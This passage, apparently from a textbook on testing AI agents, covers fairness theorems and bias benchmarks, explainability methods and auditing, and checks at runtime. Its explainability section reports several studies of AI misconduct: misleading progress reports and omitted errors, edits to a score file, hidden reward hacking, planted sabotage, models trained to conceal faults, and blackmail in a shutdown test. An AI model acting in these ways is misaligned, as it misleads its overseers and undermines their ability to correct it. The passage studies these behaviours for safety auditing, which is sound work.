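Correcting any of these disparities makes the results worse in another way. To raise group B's predictive value to 89% while still selecting 160 of its qualified applicants, the agent could select only 20 of its unqualified applicants, or 2.5% of them. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. To satisfy the four-fifths rule by selecting more people from group B, the agent would need to select 360. Only 200 are qualified, so it would select at least 160 unqualified applicants, at least twice as many as before. The agent could instead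 reduce its selections from group A from 450 to 300, but it would then reject at least 100 qualified applicants it had been selecting.

Chouldechova shows that the conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR,

where p is the share of the group that is qualified, TPR is the share of qualified people selected, FPR is the share of unqualified people selected, and PPV is the predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, the equation forces their FPRs apart.

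COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were right because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so a program with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

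*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for programs that give each person a score between 0 and 1. It considers three fairness conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the program predicts perfectly.

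A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

A risk score meets three common fairness conditions if it is calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. If the outcome is more common in one group, a score can meet all three only by predicting perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the outcome is almost equally common in both groups. The result applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

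The conflict also affects counterfactual pair tests. An agent that ignores names and looks only at qualifications could pass every pair test and still produce the table above. Another agent might favour group A's names for half of the jobs and group B's for the rest, and its selection rates could be equal even though it often decided by name.

The theorems don't determine which criterion to use. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university places but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The choice also depends on whether selection helps people or harms them, since some courts use risk scores to set penalties and others use them to offer support. A company does best to write down its criterion and the reason for it before testing, because if it chooses afterwards, it can probably find a criterion that its agent passes.

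### Grading answers instead of actions

Many fairness tests for language models are questionnaires. In BBQ, a widely used one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, and the tester measures how far the model's answers lean towards a stereotype.

Fairness test scores can depend heavily on question format. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave BBQ and a second questionnaire to 13 models in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed in how the answer options appeared (such as lettered, numbered or bulleted) and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. Format typically explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's score, depending on the measure. Some models moved through the whole range of the rankings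 when only the format changed.

Those percentages compare the effect of format with the noise between repeated runs, so they can be high even when scores barely move. The size of the changes is a better guide. On questions about physical appearance, the score of GLM 4.7 Flash rose from −0.002 to 0.122 on a scale from −1 to 1, a modest change but enough to shift the finding from no bias to some bias.

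Even a reliable questionnaire wouldn't test what an agent does. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can talk about people equally but treat them unequally. A model might give "yes" a probability of 51% for one applicant and 49% for another. If the software always takes the likelier answer, only the first applicant gets an interview. A model can also explain correctly why names should not matter and then score two identical applications differently.

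Tang and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by having two copies of a model discuss each question. When the copies disagreed, the researchers counted how often one adopted the other's answer. GLM 4.7 Flash gave way more often when told that the other speaker was Black than when told that the speaker was white, across all three question sets. It was the only one of eight models with a consistent difference of this kind. A questionnaire would not reveal this tendency, which might lead a support agent to yield to some customers' demands more readily than to others'.

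### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to measure decisions. They wrote 48 short profiles: 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The profiles contain no name, pronoun, age or location, and no school or employer that would suggest a group. The researchers then made six copies of each profile and added names that Americans associate with white, Black or Hispanic men or women.

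For every copy, the model decides whether to interview, approve or escalate, and gives a score. Job applicants get a quality score from 0 to 100, and the other two domains use five-point scales for the interest rate and the urgency of the case. The score matters because a lender could approve two people equally often but charge one of them more. Four versions of the prompt instruct the model to decide directly, reason first, imagine a panel discussion, or optionally ask for more information. A fifth controls for length with a neutral instruction about as long as the one to reason first.

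The team collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Each decision came from a separate call, so a model could not compare the copies.

#### A correction for chance

Models often give different scores to the same profile under the same name. Haiku did so on about two thirds of repeated calls. To tell whether names affect scores, a tester has to compare the score differences between names with this variation.

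In an early draft, Morla and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile and divided it by the average gap between two identical runs. The result was about 2.4, which they took for substantial discrimination. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are, even if all of them come from the same source. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2.534σ for six draws and 1.128σ for two, so

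2.534σ / 1.128σ = 2.25.

Nearly all of the apparent discrimination came from the number of groups compared. If scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.50 times as large for three groups as for two, and 2.73 times as large for ten. Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. If a model's decisions are random, with a 10% chance of yes, a set of six is 2.6 times as likely as a set of two to include both answers.

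The remedy is to compare the gap among six names with the gap among six draws of noise. Across 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt, the gap exceeded the noise level in 32 with the uncorrected method and in 10 with the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from Llama, whose outputs vary so little between runs in some settings that almost any difference looks large by comparison. Morla and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the mistake, which anyone comparing several groups could make.

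#### The remaining effect

A gap can be small and still always favour the same group. To check for this, the researchers averaged each group's scores across profiles, then shuffled the six labels within each profile 10,000 times. If the labels don't affect the scores, the group averages in the shuffled data should often be as far apart as the real ones.

After adjustment for the number of tests, 4 of 34 combinations showed an effect, all in hiring (two with Sonnet, one with Fable and one with Llama). In each, the names associated with white men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. That gap is well within the random variation of a single call. Lending and triage showed no such effect.

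One of the four also fell below the four-fifths threshold. When told to decide directly, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each group had 48 decisions (24 profiles, each run twice), of which 24 and 31 respectively were to advance the applicant.

The direction of the bias isn't settled, so testers have to look for it both ways. In one of Haiku's hiring results, Black men's names scored lowest, with the widest gap in the study (4.5 points), though the result narrowly missed significance. Morla and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which Black women's names drew the least favourable advice.

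The absence of other effects is only partly reassuring, because the test could have missed smaller ones. In hiring, the design had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 times. The researchers recommend 36 profiles with three runs each to detect the smaller shift reliably.

#### Limits

The benchmark is named for agents, but each decision is a single call to a model. The panel is imaginary, and no tools run. Requests for more information go unanswered, and the model still has to give a decision. By the definition used here, these systems are not yet agents, so the results can't show how a biased choice early in a run affects later steps.

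Names also signal more than race and sex. People associate some names with a social class, and two models that rated the names classified the Hispanic ones as belonging to people born abroad in 70% and 100% of cases. Any effect of the names therefore reflects all these signals together. Three of the four models come from one company. Morla and colleagues warn against treating a good result as clearance to deploy.

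### When instructions against bias stop working

AgentFairBench's profiles are at most 75 words long, while a real hiring agent would see a full résumé and a description of the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such context can bring back bias that was absent in a simpler test.

The researchers gave models real résumés from the IT sector and changed only the name and pronouns. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. In this simple setting, the instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. They then added the employer's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page.

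When given Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a downloadable model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages on diversity in Meta's text caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted those passages.

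Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a brief reason before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates.

The written reasons gave no warning. The researchers searched them for mentions of race or gender in the settings with a clear bias and found none. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision with the applicant's identity, and again found none. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her technical and leadership skills would transfer from the military. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly military. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer who read only one would see nothing wrong. (How far to trust stated reasons in general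 is a matter for explainability.)

Removing names would not be enough to prevent bias either. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal activity. They averaged the activity for texts about two groups, such as men and women, and took the difference as the direction that represents the distinction. While the model reads a résumé, their method moves its activity to the midpoint along that direction:

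v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where v is the activity at one point in the text, u is the direction (with length 1), ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

The edit can have side effects. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. This 13.5-point rise seems too large to come mainly from correcting bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. Closing a 12-point gap by raising only the lower group would add about 6 points to the average. A company that rents its model can't make this edit itself.

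The models in this study are more than a year old, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but for any model, a fairness result from a bare prompt may not carry over to the prompt a company uses.

### Bias that arises between agents

Some companies have several models discuss a case before deciding. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the fairness of such a group can be predicted from its members. The study used 20 systems of three different models each. Twelve predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk.

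The three models discussed each case until they all agreed, for up to five rounds. In one design, every model saw the others' answers from the start. In the other, each wrote a draft alone before reading the others' drafts. The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women for three of the income systems.

| System | Each model alone | Open discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
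| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

Discussion made the first system less fair than any of its members and the second fairer than any of its members. Across all the income systems, the median change was a 3% reduction in the accuracy gap, but in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38%. For the credit systems, the median change was an 8% reduction, but the gap grew by at least 45% in the worst 5% of comparisons.

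Madigan and colleagues also report gaps up to ten times as large as a single model's. These extreme ratios deserve less weight, because a tiny gap can grow many times larger and still be small. The income test used only 488 people, so a handful of them can change a gap by 0.02. The study covers two datasets and considers only gender. It still gives good reason to test the whole system, because testing each model separately for fairness would not have identified the bad combinations.

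### Auditing real decisions

Laboratory tests use invented applicants. According to Morla and colleagues, New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires an annual bias audit of automated tools for employment decisions, and it requires employers to publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.

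Such an audit can detect harm that counterfactual pairs miss, because it includes real differences between applicants' histories. But it can't show what caused a low impact ratio. In the earlier example, group B's ratio would be 0.53 whether the agent was ignoring group membership or using it. The ratio also doesn't show whether the agent demanded extra references from some applicants before reaching the same decision. Morla and colleagues point out that current audits don't examine this.

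Ratios are also unreliable when groups are small. Suppose six groups of 48 applicants all have a true selection rate of 58%. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 18 percentage points between the highest and lowest observed rates, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.73. A tool that treats all groups equally would therefore usually fail the four-fifths test. A company can reduce this problem by publishing the number of applicants and an uncertainty interval with every ratio.

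### What fairness tests miss

Many companies don't record their customers' race, religion or disability, sometimes for good privacy reasons. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, notes that group criteria and the usual counterfactual measures can't be applied directly to incomplete records. Testers can still write their own pairs, but only for characteristics they think of and know how to signal. AgentFairBench has no Asian names and doesn't vary age or disability, so its results don't cover those groups.

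Bias may affect only people who belong to several groups at once, such as older Black women. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 combinations. With 4,000 applicants, the average combination has 50 people and the rarest may have none. Merging groups makes the estimates more stable but can hide bias that affects only one of them.

Unequal treatment can build up over a run. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to solve a problem, and each step succeeds 99% of the time for one group and 98% for another. That one-point difference would be hard to detect by testing a single step. The difference over all ten steps is larger, but only a test of complete runs measures it. The agent succeeds for 90% of the first group and 82% of the second, so it fails nearly twice as often for the second group.

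Every criterion in this section compares people with one another. An agent that wrongly refuses 30% of qualified people in every group has equal error rates. A company could improve its fairness results by treating the better-served group worse, so it needs to report how well each group does as well as the difference between groups.

### Constructed example: the telecom agent and its customers

The phone company writes 200 complaints about slow mobile data. Each has two versions that are identical except for the customer's name, which is typical of white British customers in one and South Asian customers in the other. Staff record whether the agent hands the customer over for a repair or offers a top-up.

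The agent's choice differs between the versions in 20 pairs. In 14 of these, only the customer with the white British name gets the repair, and in 6 only the other customer does. If names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The agent also changes its choice in 18 of 200 cases when staff run the same version twice. The company concludes that it has no clear evidence of bias by name, though a small effect remains possible.

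Staff then keep the names fixed and rewrite each complaint as someone still learning English might write it. Now 40 pairs differ, and in 31 of them only the fluent writer gets the repair. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The company changes the prompt and schedules a retest, but it can't measure how the disparity affected past customers because it doesn't record their first language.

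It also repeats, with six different customer names, the ten tasks in which a customer with more than 1 GB left asks for a top-up. The agent makes the sale in all 60 runs, so every group has the same sale rate and every impact ratio is 1.

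## Explainability

A fairness test can show that an agent offers fluent writers more repairs, but not why. Explainability means finding out what produced an agent's behaviour, so that developers can correct a fault or an auditor can judge the agent's reasons. The word "explanation" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one often doesn't help with the others.

### Four kinds of explanation

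Attribution gives each part of an input a share of the credit for an output. Stated reasoning is the model's written account of its reasons, produced either before it acts (its "chain of thought") or afterwards when someone asks. Reading internal representations means translating the numbers inside the model into words. A run record is the log of messages, tool calls and results.

| Explanation | Input | Access needed | Question it can answer |
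|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One output and the input that led to it | Permission to run the model many times on altered inputs | Which parts of the input affected this output most? |
| Stated reasoning | The model's own text | The full reasoning, which some developers only summarise for customers | What reasons did the model give? |
| Reading of internal representations | The model's internal activity while it processes the text | The model's parameters, which a company that rents its model rarely has | Which concepts was the model representing at this point? |
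| Run record | Every message, call and result, with times and versions | Logging that the deployer sets up | What did the agent do, in what order, and with what information? |

The run record is the only one of the four that describes the whole run, and any company can keep one. It shows what the agent did, but people still have to infer why.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the behaviour. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave plausible reasons for decisions that changed with the applicant's name.

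In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then asked again, but wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, committing it to the option it had not preferred. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. It defended a planted factual error, or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, only 3% of the time, so it wasn't simply following whatever it had been given. Someone who read only the arguments for the planted options would think the model had made a reasoned choice, although the researchers had chosen for it.

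A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by treating it as a prediction. If the explanation for a refused repair is that the customer had not restarted her phone, adding that she had restarted it should change the agent's decision. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such experiments to evaluate tools that read a model's internal activity. One agent finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edits the prompts and records whether the behaviour changes. A second agent sees a transcript and a claim that a certain edit changes the behaviour, and judges whether the claim is true. A tool is useful if the second agent judges more accurately with it than without it. The investigations also produce written explanations, which Anthropic calls "often compelling" in a companion post but does not treat as ground truth.

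An explanation can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the mechanism. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how the model works internally. This limitation probably matters less to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent than to a scientist, because staff who know which changes to a message alter the agent's decision can act on that without knowing the mechanism.

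### Attribution in a small decision

Suppose a program decides whether to offer a customer a data top-up, and only two facts matter to it.

| What the program knows | Chance of an offer |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% |
| A: the customer complains of slow data | 30% |
| B: the customer has little data left | 40% |
| Both A and B | 90% |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the effect of adding a fact over every order in which the facts could arrive. With two facts there are two orders, so

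φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)] = ½(30 − 10) + ½(90 − 40) = 35 points,

φ(B) = ½[v(B) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(A)] = ½(40 − 10) + ½(90 − 30) = 45 points,

where v is the chance of an offer given the facts in brackets. The two values add up to 80 points, which is exactly the difference between knowing both facts and knowing neither. This is the method's main attraction, but it hides something. Alone, A adds 20 points and B adds 30. The other 30 points appear only when both facts are present, and the method splits them evenly. The values also depend on what it means not to know a fact. A tester could delete it from the input or replace it with an average customer's details, and might get different answers.

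When a tester tries to explain an agent's decision by removing steps from its run, it is hard to decide what removing a step means, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the tester deletes an account lookup at step 3 and keeps the rest, the agent has a history in which it quotes a balance it never looked up. If the tester reruns everything after step 3, the agent may take another route and never reach the decision in question. The number of combinations is much easier to handle. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to keep or remove steps in a forty-step run, but the tester can sample them.

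A correct attribution can still miss the step where the error occurred. If the agent misreads a contract date at step 3, notes that the contract is active, and restores the line at step 40, an attribution for the last step would rightly give most of the credit to the note, although the mistake happened 37 steps earlier. Mirto and colleagues' warning about testing parts separately also applies here. An omitted identity check gets no credit because it isn't in the input.

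### Stated reasoning and the hint experiment

Chen and colleagues tested stated reasoning in 2025 with an experiment that others have since adapted. The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert chose B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it. The score is

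share of switches disclosed = switches that mention the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, for a score of 25%. Models also change their answers by chance. If 40 of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, the hint caused only about 160. The score then rises to 31%, assuming all 50 mentions are among those 160.

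*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses another model to decide whether the reasoning mentions the hint, because a keyword search can give the wrong result. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might make the model reconsider option B, and the model might then correctly report the steps that led it to B. The experiments used models with only three to eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the models that companies now deploy as agents. The argument seems right, but an auditor would still want to know about the hint, because a model that moves towards whatever an expert supposedly said is easy to manipulate.

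Some researchers separate faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect the behaviour that matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

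Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. The tester cuts it short, rewords it or inserts a mistake, then lets the model answer. If a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. *Lie to Me* concludes from such work that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. In one comparison, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers used one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. A good score there is weak evidence of how faithfully the same model explains itself after a long conversation with a customer.

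Agents also explain themselves in reports to their users. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had then created one. They asked the model for a progress summary and had a grader score the summary from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the invented bug as real). The average score was 0.25. After the researchers trained the model to write reflections on its principles when interrupted, the average fell to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it in the test.

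An agent's report can be incomplete even when its answer is correct. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' cases, a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so its user didn't learn that the calculator was broken. Comparing the reply with the run record would have revealed the omission at once.

### Reading the model's internal activity

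A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, turns an activation h into a ranked list of words:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

J is the average effect of a small change to h on the model's last layer, at that point in the text and at later ones. W converts the last layer into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so that the list reflects what the activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than what comes next in one text.

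Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This change is much better evidence than the readout alone because it shows that the model used the representation.

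The method has also detected misconduct. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the programs that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it does so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count. An auditor who did not would have had to pick them out from words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", which one would expect there anyway.

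A J-lens readout without suspicious words is weak evidence that a model isn't misbehaving. The patterns that the lens reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic, and a model can still write fluently when researchers remove them. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not pass through these patterns. The lens also outputs only single words, doesn't show how they relate, and sometimes produces lists that nobody can interpret.

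*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for explaining activations in whole sentences. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description must contain the information needed to rebuild the original. The reconstructions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

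The descriptions are easier to read than lists of words, but they include invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring points in the text is more likely to be true.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with written descriptions by giving each to an automated auditor, which judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been representing in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the written descriptions on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. In one of those two, where the model had a reason to game a reward, the J-lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the written descriptions scored 10. The comparison favoured the written descriptions because the answer key came from the earlier study of them.

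### A blind audit

These demonstrations mostly start from behaviour that someone has already found. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method.

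The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
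| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only prompt the model in unusual ways. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

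There were exceptions. In one model with planted scepticism towards AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features, but in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

False leads explain part of the poor results. When the investigator used the tool meant to make models honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its effort on those. Investigators with Petri's summaries pursued ideas from them, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours they would probably have found by chatting with the models. Investigators also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the internal tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions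 about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The success rates overstate the investigator's ability, because it had ten guesses and every model had a hidden behaviour to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested a different blind auditor on the same Llama model with nothing planted in it. The auditor read a sample of answers and reached the correct conclusion, that there was no hidden behaviour, in only 49% of attempts with one system prompt and 53% with another. If one model in ten had a hidden behaviour, and an auditor caught every one but also raised a false alarm on half of the other models, only 18% of its alarms would be correct.

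*AuditBench* came out before the J-lens and the written descriptions of activations, so its results don't cover them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditing agents with their tool beat the alternatives at finding the cause of planted misbehaviour, which is encouraging, but the result concerns a single model. Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, which would make their models easier to audit than one whose faults had developed gradually.

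An audit can succeed without examining a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts and a report on each model. In two hours, the human auditor correctly identified all five models. The automated reports exposed only one saboteur. Transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage and written statements of the aim, but the agent left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of runs. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result doesn't show that an auditor would catch one that tried to hide.

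### "We can see why it acted, so we can trust it"

Developers and customers often treat an explanation as a reason for trust. Written out, the argument is:

1. The explanation reports what actually produced the action.
2. It leaves out nothing important.
3. The reasons it gives are good ones.
4. The agent will act for the same reasons in future cases.
5. Therefore we can trust the agent.

Experiments can support the claim that an explanation reports the real cause, as the swap from "spider" to "ant" did for one answer. But most explanations of an agent's behaviour are never tested this way.

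It is harder to show that an explanation leaves out nothing important. A tester can change the customer's name and rule it out as a factor if the decision stays the same. But the customer's spelling, the time of day or an old note in the account may still matter, and nobody can test every such factor.

Judging whether an agent's reasons are good requires a standard from outside the explanation. "The customer asked for a top-up" may be an excellent reason or a poor one, depending on what the company owes a customer who doesn't need it.

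The assumption about future cases can fail even when the explanation is faithful. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an existing test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and also finds material for blackmail. The model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Explicit mentions of a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the remaining runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good conduct didn't depend only on recognising the test. But that conduct did depend partly on a belief that would be false in real use, so the explanation is a reason to trust the model less.

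The argument therefore fails as a general rule, but even a partly wrong explanation can help developers find the source of a problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian cases, written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the training data and found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. That finding would hold even if the descriptions were wrong in many details.

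It seems right to use explanations in assurance as leads to check, provided that the checks are easy, such as searching data or rerunning a conversation with one sentence changed. When an auditor reports that a model has a vague hidden goal, there may be no easy check, and following a false lead can take more work than it is worth.

### What explanations miss

Staff get explanations only for the conversations they ask about. If a company handles 10,000 conversations a day and its staff can study 100 of them, they will naturally choose complaints, alarms and failed runs, so they won't examine a failure that looks like a success. The investigators in *AuditBench*, by contrast, knew that every model had something to find.

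Explanations also do little about harm that follows from clear and accurately reported reasons. An agent may sell something because its instructions reward sales, and may truthfully give that as its reason. Better access to its reasoning would only confirm it. (Checking an action against the facts the agent has read is a different method.)

### Constructed example: explaining the telecom agent

Testing found five runs in which the agent falsely told a customer that a fault was fixed. The phone company rents its model, so staff can't read the model's internal activity, but they have the run records and the agent's written reasoning. In all five runs, the reasoning includes some version of "the account shows no open fault, so the problem is resolved". The run records show that the agent read the account and that the account listed no fault.

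Staff treat this as a lead and run the five tasks eight times each. The agent gives false reassurance in 31 of the 40 runs. When they add a sentence to the account page explaining that new faults can take a day to appear, the number falls to 6. With an unrelated sentence of the same length instead, it is 30. The company adds the explanation to every account page and schedules new tests, because five tasks are weak evidence for a general claim.

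Nobody asks why the agent sold top-ups to customers with more than 1 GB left, because those runs passed. The agent's reasoning in those runs is short and accurate: the customer asked for a top-up, the agent checked the usage and stated the price, and the policy allows the sale.

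## Checks while the agent is running

Tests before release can't reveal every problem with an agent. Real customers will send the telecom agent requests that its testers never imagined. In ten days it will handle over 300 times as many conversations as the company's test set contains, so rare failures will start to appear. Conditions will also change, for example when the company raises a price or the developer updates the model. A company can use six kinds of check to deal with these problems while the agent is running.

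| Check | How it works | Records, detects or prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Stores every message, tool call and result | Only records |
| Monitor | Scores a run under way and raises an alarm | Detects; prevents harm only if something stops the run in time |
| Gate | Can refuse a tool call before it takes effect | Prevents |
| Human approval | A person must agree before the agent acts | Prevents, if the person notices the problem |
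| Staged release | A few customers get the new version first | Limits how many people a failure affects |
| Incident reporting | Someone documents a failure, its cause and the repair | Records; can help to prevent a repeat |

Investigators and monitors depend on logs, although logs don't prevent failures themselves. Pan and colleagues advise companies to record the deployment's configuration, the information the agent retrieved, the permissions checked and any human intervention. They also recommend measuring how much work the agent did, because ten failures in 1,000 conversations are much worse than ten in a million.

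### How a gate works

Suppose the telecom agent asks to restore a line. A gate handles the request in five steps:

1. The agent's software sends the proposed call to the gate instead of to the tool.
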